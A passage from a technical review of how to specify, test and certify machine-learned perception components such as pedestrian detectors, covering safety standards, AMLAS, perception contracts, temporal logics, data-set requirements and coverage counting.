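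Salay and Czarnecki's longer report covers 83 methods (the extra eight appear to be coding guidelines). More usefully, they examine how many methods for checking software remain if there is no specification, and how many remain if nobody can read the implementation. They gave each recommended method a weight of one and each highly recommended method two, then calculated the share of the total weight that remained, averaged over the four ASILs. They use "verification" to mean reviewing and analysing the software, as distinct from running tests.

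| Situation | Review and analysis remaining | Testing remaining |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector has both problems. If either problem alone rules out a method, at most 26% of review and analysis can remain, and between 49% and 52% of testing. These figures depend on the authors' judgement about each method. The weights reflect how strongly the standard recommends a method, which may have little to do with how many errors the method catches.

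### What aviation concluded, and what has changed since

Aviation's standards bodies reached a similar view of their own documents. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021) compares the standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware with the way people typically develop learned components. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (ER-022, 2021) is the European edition. According to Warwick's summary in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the existing standards are not adequate for certifying artificial intelligence in safety-critical systems, and people will have to develop new ways of showing compliance.

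The result was not very surprising, because EUROCAE describes the report's purpose as understanding how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used. Dmitriev and colleagues say that the report gives no detailed information on individual objectives. They went through the DO-178C objectives themselves and concluded that a learned component could meet all of those for level D.

Later papers mostly agree with the earlier diagnosis. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) finds that current aerospace standards are not directly applicable, because data specify the behaviour, the models are uncertain, and engineers can verify only a limited amount by looking inside them. Bezzecchi and colleagues repeat the conclusion that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. For cars, *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving truck developer Torc, still cites the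 gaps that Salay found in ISO 26262. It says that newer standards call for rigour without prescribing specific techniques, although Torc was promoting a technique of its own.

ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gives the end of 2026 as the planned publication date for aviation's replacement. That is five years after the same working group published its concerns.

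### Comparing it with hand-written vision and with people

Programmers wrote computer vision by hand long before they trained it. Suppose a team hand-codes a pedestrian detector that looks for tall shapes with strong vertical edges and a rounded top. The team has no better definition of "pedestrian" than it would with a learned detector, and it still has to measure how often the program is wrong. Both problems come from the task of recognising pedestrians, not from learning.

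But the team can read its rule. They can trace the code to it and use structural coverage to find any branch that the rule does not account for. They can also predict, before testing, that the program may miss a person in a wheelchair. As Salay and Czarnecki note, people can spot bad logic in a readable pedestrian detector even without a specification, because everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians.

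Some learned components do have simple requirements, but this does not make their weights any easier to read. Luettig and colleagues built a network that identifies the colour of an LED connected to an aircraft computer, based on how the voltage varies with the current. The network must name the colour, or report an error if the device is unknown.

Developers gave up readability in stages. AVSI describes how programmers first wrote all the rules, then let training weight the features they had chosen, and later let training find the features too. Some older detectors combine a body template that people can interpret with details learned from examples. So there is no sharp line between programmed and learned vision, but a modern deep network is far past the point where a reviewer could follow the design.

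Human drivers and ships' lookouts provide a stronger objection to the standards. They qualify through training, eyesight checks and tests of skill, although nobody has written a complete specification of what they must recognise or traced their brain cells to requirements. This is good evidence that safe perception does not require a complete specification.

The human driving test is weaker evidence that a similar test would be enough for a network. A driving examiner can generalise from a short drive because the candidate sees much as the examiner does, and people have long experience of how drivers fail. If a candidate stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat, the examiner can safely assume that a red coat would make no difference, but with a network somebody has to check. Every car with the same frozen model will also make the same mistake on the same image, whereas different people make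 different mistakes.

| Mismatch | Does hand-written vision share it? | Do people share it? | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complete specification | Yes | Yes | Degree |
| Weights do not trace to requirements | No | Yes, nobody can trace a brain | Kind |
| Structural coverage says little | No | Does not apply | Kind, because there is no readable design to cover |
| Error rates need statistical measurement | Yes | Yes | Degree |
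| Nobody can read off behaviour between tests | Rarely | Yes, but experience with other people helps | Kind |

The three differences of kind all arise because nobody can read the learned component's design. A better specification would not make it readable. On Salay and Czarnecki's figures, a complete specification of "pedestrian" would make nearly all of ISO 26262's testing methods usable again, but about three quarters of its review and analysis methods would still be unusable.

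## Can the behaviour of a perception component be specified at all?

Nobody has a complete specification of "pedestrian", so researchers have proposed partial specifications, which cover some of what a component must do and leave the rest to be learned from examples. Some specify what the component should detect, such as a person standing on a crossing. Others specify only how its outputs should behave, for example that they should not change when there is frost on the lens.

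### From a safety requirement to a model requirement

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for building a safety case for a learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The method has six stages and produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency braking system.

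Engineers start with a safety requirement on the whole system and decide what the component must contribute, without mentioning machine learning. Developers then translate this into requirements on the model. These requirements must always cover performance, which is how well the model scores on some measurable quantity, and robustness, which is whether it keeps performing when its inputs differ from the training data, as they might on a flooded road.

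Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, use the example of a self-driving car that must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The car's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it is meant to work, is British roads in daylight and variable weather. They derive five requirements for the object detector from the stopping requirement and the ODD.

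| Requirement on the detector | Reason |
|---|---|
| From 50 metres away, identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct positions | The car must be able to stop comfortably from 60 km/h |
| Miss a pedestrian in no more than 1 in 5 frames | The next component ignores changes that last a single frame |
| Place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position | This leaves enough of a safety margin |
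| Perform as required in every situation within the ODD | Outside the ODD, the car switches to a fail-safe or manual mode |
| Perform as required despite defined failures elsewhere in the system | Parts wear out, and lenses get scratched |

This is much better than "detect pedestrians", because a tester with labelled video can check the first three. Reviewers can also question its figures. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking slows the car by 20 km/h per second, so stopping from 60 km/h takes three seconds. At an average of 30 km/h, the car would cover 25 metres in that time, not 50. The other 25 metres would allow 1.5 seconds for noticing the pedestrian and deciding to stop, but the paper does not give that explanation.

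The one-in-five rule is also ambiguous. A detector that misses 20% of frames at random satisfies it on average but misses two or more frames in about a quarter of all runs of five.

Gauerhof and colleagues trained a detector on a public collection of driving videos. They measured its miss rate in single images, averaged over settings that range from few false alarms to many. It missed 29% of pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, 47% of those between 50 and 75 pixels, and 8% of unobstructed ones between 100 and 200 pixels. The requirement applies at 50 metres, where an adult 1.7 metres tall would appear about 47 pixels tall if the car's camera had a view 50 degrees wide. That is slightly smaller than any pedestrian in these results.

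They could not check the one-in-five rule or either robustness requirement. They also derived requirements on the training data, and the videos did not meet several of them.

The translation into model requirements needs as much care as Jackson's lift. One AMLAS example requires the model to locate a feature within 5 pixels. With the same assumed camera, 5 pixels at 50 metres is about 18 cm from side to side, well within the 50 cm allowed. But if the camera is 1.3 metres above a flat road and the software judges distance by where a person's feet meet the road, a 5-pixel error could put the person 8 metres too far away. Simulating a system that meets the model requirements, to see whether it behaves safely, should expose this mistake. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking the translation either this way or by expert review.

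Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge a "semantic gap" between what people intend and the explicit requirements, and they think a complete set of requirements is very hard to write for an open environment. The requirements for the crossing specify what the component must detect, but only by using the word "pedestrian", and the people who label the test images decide what that word means.

The York group has since criticised its own method. In a survey of the field, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (2025), Shahbeigi and Hawkins write that AMLAS makes clear what developers need to demonstrate but gives no detailed techniques for demonstrating it. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi published a journal version of the method, *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, the same year.

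Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, supply some of the missing detail for a car that keeps itself in its lane. They use a template with slots for the conditions, the quantity measured, the limit, the number of frames, the probability of failure and the confidence. For example, the error in the car's estimated position across the lane must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. (They also derive accuracy figures for the model from a safety target.)

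They treat robustness as the same performance requirements repeated in different conditions. Engineers start with one small part of the ODD, such as a sunny motorway, then add rain, and continue until the parts together cover everything relevant. This is easier to test than a general demand for robustness, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten attributes with three values each give 59,049 combinations. Their method reduces the number by leaving out attributes that do not affect the model, such as air temperature, so someone has to know which attributes affect it.

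### Using people as the standard

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, require that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the model's either, which avoids having to define the object.

To apply this, they need to measure how much an image has changed to the human eye. They start from an existing measure of image quality called visual information fidelity (VIF), which is 1 when the changed image is as good as the original and falls towards 0 as it gets worse. The visual change is then

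Δ = 1 − VIF

except that Δ is 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image. There are two requirements:

- **Correctness-preservation:** the model's accuracy on images with Δ up to a threshold *t*c must be at least its accuracy on the originals.
- **Prediction-preservation:** the share of the model's answers that stay the same, for Δ up to a threshold *t*p, must be at least the share that stay the same under the very slightest changes. Nobody has to label the images for this one.

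The thresholds come from an experiment with about 2,000 people. Hu and colleagues used a checklist of hazards for computer vision to choose eight kinds of image change, including frost, blur, brightness and noise. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second, then said whether it showed a car. Each kind of change had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. Each threshold is the point at which people's performance dropped by a statistically significant amount. For frost, *t*c was 0.84 and *t*p was 0.91, so people could still recognise cars in badly degraded images.

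The team then tested 13 existing image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The models' accuracy fell by at most about half a percentage point on ordinary photographs, but by as much as eight points on a collection of tiny, blurry images.

The test was also so strict that one model, ResNet50, would have failed even with a perfect score on noisy photographs. It scored 99.5% on clean photographs and 99.1% on noisy ones. Given the statistical uncertainty that Hu and colleagues report, it needed to score a percentage point higher on the noisy photographs than on the clean ones. A larger test would reduce the uncertainty and make a pass possible. Hu and colleagues also point out that nobody had trained these models on the full range of changes that people tolerate, and suggest that doing so might enable a model to pass.

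These requirements constrain how the outputs behave but specify very little about what the component should recognise. A model that answered "not a car" to every image would meet both, because frost would never change its answers or its accuracy. Developers therefore still need a separate accuracy requirement.

The thresholds depend on the images as well. For frost, *t*c was 0.84 on the photographs but 0.61 on the tiny images, so a manufacturer with a different camera might have to repeat the experiment. The thresholds also depend on the number of participants, since a smaller experiment would need a larger drop in human performance to detect one, and would therefore give a higher threshold. Human performance may also be the wrong standard in thick fog, where drivers can hit pedestrians they cannot see.

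### How large an error the controller can survive

Perception contracts start from the controller, the software that uses the perception component's output to steer, brake or fly the vehicle. Chiao Hsieh, Sayan Mitra and colleagues first applied them to lane keeping in cars.

Suppose a car needs 20 metres to stop, and its controller brakes once the perceived distance to an obstacle falls to 30 metres. If the obstacle is actually 20 metres away, the car will still stop in time as long as the perception component overestimates the distance by no more than 10 metres. At 80 metres, an overestimate of 40 metres does no harm. A missed obstacle counts as an infinite overestimate, which is also harmless at 80 metres, but if the car misses the obstacle at 20 metres, it will brake too late to stop. Underestimates only make the car brake early. A contract records which outputs are acceptable in each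 true situation.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract *M* as a function that gives, for each true state *x*, a set *M*(*x*) of permitted outputs. It must meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment that the contract covers, the component's actual output lies within *M*(*x*).
- **Correctness:** if the controller receives any outputs within *M*(*x*), the system meets its safety requirement.

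This closely matches Jackson's formula, *E*, *S* ⊢ *R*. The contract is the specification *S*, the equations for the vehicle's movement belong to *E*, and proving correctness means proving *R*. The proof does not involve the neural network, so engineers can use established mathematical tools for it.

Li and colleagues apply the method to an aircraft that lands itself using a camera, beginning 2,300 metres from touchdown, and to a drone that flies through a series of gates. They sample positions and lighting conditions, run the real perception software on each, and fit a contract wide enough to contain a chosen share of its outputs. If the contract is too wide for the controller to handle, their algorithm narrows the range of conditions and fits a new contract. It stops when it finds a proof or a counterexample, such as a landing with the sun low. In both cases they found conditions under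 which the proof succeeds, so the method also helps engineers set the boundaries of the ODD.

Only correctness has a proof, however. Conformance rests on sampling, because the component is too complex for existing tools to verify. If a share *p̂* of *n* random samples conforms, then with probability 1 − δ the true share is at least

*p̂* − √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

About 15,000 samples keep the gap within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Keeping it within a hundredth of a point takes about 150 million. Strictly, the formula applies only if the engineers choose the contract before drawing the samples, but this algorithm fits the contract to those same samples. A fresh set of samples would solve that problem.

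At 30 images a second, a component that conforms to its contract on 99% of images will still violate it about once every three seconds. Many of these violations will do no harm, but the proof does not cover them.

Mitra's group has also used contracts while the vehicle is moving. The true state is then unknown, so the software must work backwards from the perceived value. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes a function that estimates the error in each output so that the controller can allow for it. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, instead estimate the set of true states that could have produced the output, and the controller acts on the riskiest. They tested this in simulation on 45 driving scenarios in which an uncorrected cruise control had caused a safety violation. The correction prevented the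 violation in 33, and journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 violations to a contract that did not fully conform.

Unlike the requirements of Hu and colleagues, a contract relates the component's outputs to the true state of the world. It works best when that state is a number somebody can measure, such as an aircraft's distance from the runway. For a pedestrian detector, the state would include whether a pedestrian is ahead, and somebody would still have to decide what counts as a pedestrian.

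### Requirements on sequences of detections

Some rules for a detector can be checked without labelled data. For example, a detector that reports a pedestrian should not lose her for one frame and then find her again. Georgios Fainekos and colleagues have developed logics for stating such rules, including Timed Quality Temporal Logic and Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic. Temporal logic adds terms such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. These versions can also refer to the objects a detector reports in each frame and to their type, confidence score and position.

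For example, a rule might be that whenever the detector reports a pedestrian with a score above 0.7, it must report a pedestrian in an overlapping position in the next frame with a score above 0.5. If the detector reports a pedestrian with a score of 0.8 in one frame and nothing in the next, it breaks the rule. A computer can check this over thousands of hours of unlabelled video, because the check only compares the detector's outputs with one another.

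The rule needs exceptions, because a real pedestrian may step behind a van. It also does not cover pedestrians the detector never reports, so a detector that reported nothing would satisfy it. Like the requirements of Hu and colleagues, it concerns how the outputs behave.

The same kind of logic can make the one-in-five rule unambiguous. Engineers could write that in every five consecutive frames showing a pedestrian, the detector must report the pedestrian in at least four. This version specifies what the detector must detect, but engineers again need labels to check it.

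### Stating a probability precisely

Perception requirements often need a probability, which is easy to put in the wrong place. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) extends FRET, a NASA tool that translates restricted English into formal logic. One of the paper's examples is a requirement about runway incursions, in which something is on a runway that should be clear. The tool divides the requirement into fields.

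| Field | Runway requirement |
|---|---|
| Scope | In automatic take-off mode |
| Condition | Whenever there is a runway incursion |
| Component | The sensor selection component shall |
| Probability | With probability above 0.99 |
| Timing | At the next time point |
| Response | Report the incursion |

FRET applies the probability only to what follows the condition, so the component has to detect more than 99% of the incursions that occur. If the 0.99 applied to the whole statement "if there is an incursion, the component reports it", a component that never detects an incursion could pass. For example, if incursions happen in one take-off in 1,000, the statement is still true of the other 999 because there was nothing to report.

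Mavridou and colleagues could express in FRET 334 of the 391 requirements they collected. These included all 21 from the aerospace company RTX for a system that combines learned and traditional sensors during taxiing, take-off and landing. Most of the remaining 57 needed features that FRET lacks, such as a time window that does not start at zero.

In one of the RTX requirements, the English text gives the probability of detecting an incursion as greater than "0.99%", and the formal version has 0.9999. Read literally, the English would allow the detector to miss 99 incursions in 100, while the formal version allows it to miss one in 10,000. Engineers need to check that formal requirements have the intended meaning whether or not the component was learned from data. The RTX partner spent about 30 hours over several months doing this.

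FRET gives a precise meaning to every part of the sentence except the part about perception. "Incursion" is the name of a variable, and somebody outside the tool has to decide when it is true. The probability also means little until somebody specifies which incursions it covers, in what weather and at which airports.

### Using another model to judge the images

In *Fighting AI with AI*, Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) propose filling in those variables with a vision-language model, which learns from images and text together and can score how well a caption fits a picture. The first part of their proposal, REACT, uses a large language model to turn ordinary English into formal requirements. The second, SemaLens, uses the vision-language model to check images against those requirements.

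The example is an experimental NASA rover that must follow a path until it reaches a traffic cone. REACT generates several possible readings of this requirement, written in English, and shows the engineer concrete situations in which they differ. The engineer accepts or rejects each situation until one reading is left, and REACT translates that reading into temporal logic. SemaLens then determines, for each image from the rover, whether the rover is on the path and whether it has reached a cone. It uses CLIP, a vision-language model, to score how well the image matches a caption for each condition, and the condition counts as true if the score is above 0.4. In the example's short image sequence, the requirement is met from the third image onwards.

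The paper also suggests using such scores to find gaps in a set of test images, for example a lack of images showing rain, and generating new images to fill them. It does not evaluate these ideas, so it gives no figures for how often CLIP mistakes something else for a cone.

This proposal comes closest to specifying what the perception component should see, because the requirement uses the word "cone" and a computer can apply it to raw images. But CLIP learned what a cone is from examples, and it has no specification either. If CLIP and the rover's perception software learned from similar pictures, they may make the same mistakes. CLIP dates from 2021, and newer models are far better at interpreting images and would make fewer mistakes, but engineers would still have to show how many.

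### What remains unspecified

Shahbeigi and Hawkins conclude in their survey that a full specification is impractical but a partial one is viable, with monitoring during use to cover some of the gaps. They call "pedestrian" an inherently unspecifiable concept. They also found no agreed definition of robustness and few concrete solutions for traceability.

It also describes attempts to write down more of the concept itself. Salay and Czarnecki have suggested representing a pedestrian as a jointed wire figure. This is more intuitive than a pattern of pixels, but it has the same problem with a person in a wheelchair as the rule about arms and legs. Other researchers combine neural networks with explicit rules about the subject, which can exclude some absurd answers, such as a pedestrian with no body.

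The partial specifications are more useful together than separately. The detector that reports nothing satisfies the rule about consecutive frames but fails the crossing requirements. A detector that finds most pedestrians but keeps losing them for a frame might pass an accuracy test but fail that rule. A contract can show which of the remaining errors matter to the controller. With all of these, engineers could specify much of a detector's behaviour in terms a tester can check.

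They would still have no rule for deciding whether a particular image contains a pedestrian. They depend on people's labels for that, and people do not apply their own concepts consistently. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people sorted the same web pages into categories twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of their labels were the same the second time.

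## Can a data set take the place of a specification?

Developers who cannot write a rule for "pedestrian" can still collect thousands of labelled pictures of pedestrians. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) repeats the slogan "data is the new specification". The idea is that examples give a training procedure the detail that DO-178C's low-level requirements give a programmer. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the selected data largely determine the component's final behaviour. For examples to replace requirements, engineers must be able to state what the data should contain, check that the data contain it, and trace the results.

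### Breaking the ODD into parameters

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes an operational design domain (ODD) as a set of parameters. Each has a range of permitted values and, where relevant, a distribution showing how often those values occur. Parameters can describe the surroundings (rain, brightness), the aircraft's state (altitude, pitch) or the health of the system, such as whether a sensor has failed.

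One example is a learned component for use during take-off. Its operational design domain has two parameters, an altitude between −1,300 and 15,000 feet and a speed between zero and Mach 0.4. The developers have too few recorded take-offs from below sea level to train the model on, so they limit it to altitudes of zero and above, and the rest of the component must handle lower altitudes.

Ranges are not enough by themselves. An aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet is within both the speed and altitude ranges, but no runway is that high. The ranges can also be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, and if nobody thought of them when setting the ranges, the mistake might be discovered only in service.

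For a camera, the operating conditions must also be translated into properties of the image, because its input is an image rather than an altitude. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked through this step in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* for a component that finds the runway during landing. They define the aircraft's position and attitude with six parameters, such as distance from the aiming point (0.08 to 3 nautical miles) and roll (up to 10 degrees either way). Geometry then determines where the runway can appear in the image. There is no such formula for weather, so they suggest translating it into properties such as contrast and brightness, but somebody has to justify that translation.

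### Requirements on the data

Once developers have an ODD, they can write data quality requirements. The four in this table all appear in the *Concept Paper* (2024), early guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

| Property | Meaning | How a pedestrian data set could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The data cover the whole ODD | It has no pictures taken in fog |
| Representativeness | Conditions occur in the specified proportions | Half the pictures show snow, for a city that rarely gets any |
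| Accuracy | Labels are correct and precise enough | A labeller overlooks a child behind a parked car |
| Independence | The test data are separate from the training data | Neighbouring frames of one video go into both sets |

For safety-related uses, EASA asks that the test set share no data points with the training and validation sets. This definition of independence can be too narrow, because two video frames a thirtieth of a second apart are different data points but nearly the same picture. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines independence more broadly, to include leakage through the data's sources and collection methods.

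*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) points out that labels need their own detailed requirements, which general data requirements often overlook. For a pedestrian detector, the labelling instructions might have to specify whether someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, and whether the bounding box should include the bicycle.

### Counting the empty cells

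Suppose the ODD of a pedestrian detector has only three parameters. The light is day 80% of the time, dusk 5% and night 15%. The weather is dry 85% of the time, rainy 14% and foggy 1%. Of the pedestrians, 99% are on foot and 1% use a wheelchair. These values make 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, or cells. If the parameters are independent of one another, a team that collects 10,000 pictures of pedestrians at random should expect roughly these numbers:

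| Light | Weather | On foot | In a wheelchair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Dry | 6,732 | 68 |
| Day | Rain | 1,109 | 11 |
| Day | Fog | 79 | 0.8 |
| Dusk | Dry | 421 | 4 |
| Dusk | Rain | 69 | 0.7 |
| Dusk | Fog | 5 | 0.05 |
| Night | Dry | 1,262 | 13 |
| Night | Rain | 208 | 2 |
| Night | Fog | 15 | 0.15 |

On average, about three of the 18 cells will be empty, nearly always those for wheelchair users in bad weather. Only one picture in 200,000 shows a wheelchair user at dusk in fog, so a team would need about two million random pictures to get ten such pictures. The team would do better to photograph wheelchair users on foggy evenings.

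EASA suggests this kind of count as one way to assess completeness. Because the number of cells grows quickly, testers often aim only for pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values from two different attributes occurs at least once. The example has 21 such pairs, and nine pictures can cover them all. Even ten attributes with three values each have only 405 pairs.

However, a data set can include almost every pair of features and still lack many full combinations. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) analysed about 1,100 hours of driving data. Only five pairs of features never occurred, but about half of the full combinations of road and traffic features were missing.

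Counting the cells requires a record of the conditions in which the data were collected. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, found that driving data sets rarely include exact weather conditions or label temporary changes such as roadworks. They propose estimating past weather from an online archive and using public maps to find places that the data lack, such as cobbled streets and low bridges.

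Filling the rare cells makes the data less representative. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure the mismatch for each parameter with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) · ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

Here *P*(*x*) is the intended share of each value and *Q*(*x*) is its share in the data. *D* is zero when they match. EASA sets no limits, so Stefani and colleagues propose their own, from "excellent" below 0.05 to "fail" at 0.5 and above. (They rejected the more familiar chi-squared test because their data sets were large. If wheelchair users made up 1.1% of the pictures instead of 1%, that test would accept 10,000 pictures and reject a million.)

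In the pedestrian example, the team could add 50 pictures of wheelchair users in each of the nine combinations of light and weather. Wheelchair users would then make up 5.3% of the data instead of 1%, but *D* for this parameter would be only 0.03, which is still "excellent". So the conflict between completeness and representativeness looks manageable.

The same scale is much too lenient when rare conditions are missing, because the formula gives them little weight. If the team left out wheelchair users altogether, *D* would be about 0.08, which counts as "good". However, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) warns that rare events with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as frequent, milder ones. Stefani and colleagues follow this check with a separate completeness check, which should catch the omission.

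### Tracing a model back to its data

A weight has no requirement of its own, but it came from data, so *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) concludes that tracing it means mapping the data to requirements. For the pedestrian detector, the chain might look like this:

| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Safety requirement | The car must stop for pedestrians on a crossing |
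| Model requirement | Detect wheelchair users in rain from 50 metres away |
| Data requirement | At least 500 training and 300 test pictures of wheelchair users in rain, from 20 or more streets |
| Data set | Version 12, with the source and labeller of every picture |
| Training run | Run 47, with its code, settings and random starting weights |
| Model version | 3.1 |

Engineers can use forward links to check whether anyone collected the pictures, and backward links to find pictures that fall outside the ODD. The draft aviation standard that Cappi and colleagues follow uses tracing in both directions for these purposes. If version 3.1 fails to detect a wheelchair user, engineers can trace the failure back through the training run to the raw data, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe. They may find that the labellers overlooked several other wheelchair users.

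The links lead only to the model as a whole, so the records show how developers produced it but not why it gave a particular answer.

The data requirement seems to be the weakest part in practice. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), an interview study, six practitioners said they had no requirements for data variety and no criteria for completeness. They gave this as a reason why data selection was disconnected from the requirements.

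### Does covering more situations find more faults?

Developers can use the same grid to plan tests. In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) propose measuring the share of a defined set of situations that a robot's tests have included. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to robustness requirements for car cameras. They list five groups of ways a camera's images can get worse, 22 in all, and give each way two or three states. For example, a lens may have no scratches, tolerable scratches or severe scratches.

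The combinations within each group form grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 cells. Each cell becomes a condition attached to a performance requirement, such as detecting pedestrians from 50 metres away with a scratched and partly obstructed lens. The resulting 252 conditions leave out combinations of problems from different groups, such as an ageing lens in low light. Including all of those would give about 81 million conditions. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment, so it does not show whether requirements written this way make a detector safer.

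Researchers have run small experiments on situation coverage in simulators. Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, tested a drone in a simulated mine, where five factors with two values each gave 32 situations. They planted three faults, including a three-second delay in detecting people, and the tests detected safety violations caused by each fault. They did not compare situation coverage with a simpler way of choosing tests.

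*Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* (Proma and Alexander, 2023) compares two ways of choosing test conditions for a simulated car at a road junction. One method favoured the conditions it had tested least often, and the other chose at random. Random testing revealed more failures, although Proma and Alexander had expected the first method to be better at revealing planted faults. Chance probably had a large effect, because in one case the car failed less often with a fault than without any.

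On this evidence, situation coverage is more useful for recording what people have tested than for finding faults. Even the record needs careful interpretation. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) gives a warehouse example in which four of the 16 situations never occur in the tests. All four combine a doorway with an obstacle, and the safety calculation then leaves them out, as the paper acknowledges.

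A full cell is also weaker evidence than it looks. Alexander and colleagues point out that every such grid depends on a "uniformity hypothesis", the assumption that the system behaves, or at least fails, the same way throughout a cell. A reader can confirm this assumption for the spoiler rule but not for a neural network.

### The dispute over data as a specification

Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. A specification can cover infinitely many cases, whereas a data set contains answers only for the cases in it. Two networks can give the same output on all 10,000 training pictures and different outputs on the next one, and nothing in the data determines which is right. Training does not count as verification either, because it fits the model to those same examples.

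The labels may also be wrong. If labellers mislabelled 100 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set, they would have made more errors than a detector that missed only 20. Cappi and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their simulated images, because software calculates the runway's corners from its known position. This works well for objects with a measured position, but it does not define which people count as pedestrians.

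Conditions that nobody listed are harder to handle. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for inputs that look ordinary on every listed parameter but differ on one that is missing. In their take-off example, the missing parameter is air temperature. The same airspeed is a lower Mach number in warm air, so the model may respond as if the aircraft were flying more slowly. A monitor may be unable to detect such inputs, because engineers who knew to check for the missing condition would have listed it as a parameter. Alexander and colleagues imagine a delivery robot whose developers planned for ice but not for snow. The robot skids towards a crowd of children, even though its tests could have covered every combination of the listed conditions.

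A model can also fit the data for the wrong reason, like the classifier in the tank story. Cappi and colleagues sort the visual cues for a runway by how much a model should depend on them. The model should use the runway's shape and markings. Tyre marks may help, but it must work without them, and the colour of the surrounding vegetation should make no difference. They suggest using tools that estimate which parts of an image influenced the model's answer. Developers have to notice that a model depends on green grass before they know to add runways in deserts and snow to the data.

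The same project shows how data can determine the specification. Its first image generator could not produce bad weather, so the team restricted the ODD to clear daylight. The team later added a flight simulator that can produce other conditions. Narrowing the ODD was more honest than claiming to cover rain without any pictures of it. The team's check of representativeness was weaker, because it assumed that the test set represented the ODD and compared the training set with it, which cannot reveal a condition missing from both.

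The best reply to these objections comes from Salay and colleagues themselves, who observe that a learned component has several levels of specification. Developers can state its high-level requirements completely, write detailed requirements for the data, and verify the data against them. On this view, the specification is the document that describes what to collect, rather than the images. Reviewers can read that document and notice that it does not mention snow. Alexander and colleagues add that anyone who calls a set of tests adequate is already claiming that it covers enough situations, so it is better to write those situations down. Kaakai and colleagues also want developers to study unexpected inputs encountered in service and extend the ODD where necessary.

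This is a good defence of data requirements, but such requirements specify the data and leave open how the model behaves between the examples. That may be acceptable where a failure would be minor. Salay and colleagues base their doubts about high ASILs on the "curse of dimensionality", meaning that each new parameter multiplies the number of cells. Adding a parameter with three values to the pedestrian example would increase the number of cells from 18 to 54, with the same 10,000 pictures to fill them.

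## How does a safety target become an accuracy figure?

Requirements on data determine which pictures developers collect, but not how many mistakes the trained model may make on them. Safety engineers start with a limit on how often an aircraft or car may fail. Pai's paper on the aircraft braking aid works through the steps from that limit to an accuracy figure for the model and is, as far as Pai knows, the first to do so systematically for a learned component.

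### From flight hours to signs

The hazard is minor, so the braking aid's alert for No Entry signs may malfunction at most once in 1,000 flight hours on average. It can malfunction by sounding when there is no sign or by staying silent when there is one.

Engineers divide this allowance among the parts of the system with a fault tree, a diagram that traces the hazard down to the events that could cause it. The alert malfunctions if the cockpit warning system malfunctions, if the braking controller sends it the wrong signal, or if some other hardware fails. The controller may send the wrong signal because the learned component did not recognise the sign. Any one of these events is enough to make the alert malfunction, so their probabilities roughly add up, and the total must stay within the allowance.

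Fault trees conventionally leave out software errors, but Pai includes the learned component, whose failure probability engineers can estimate.

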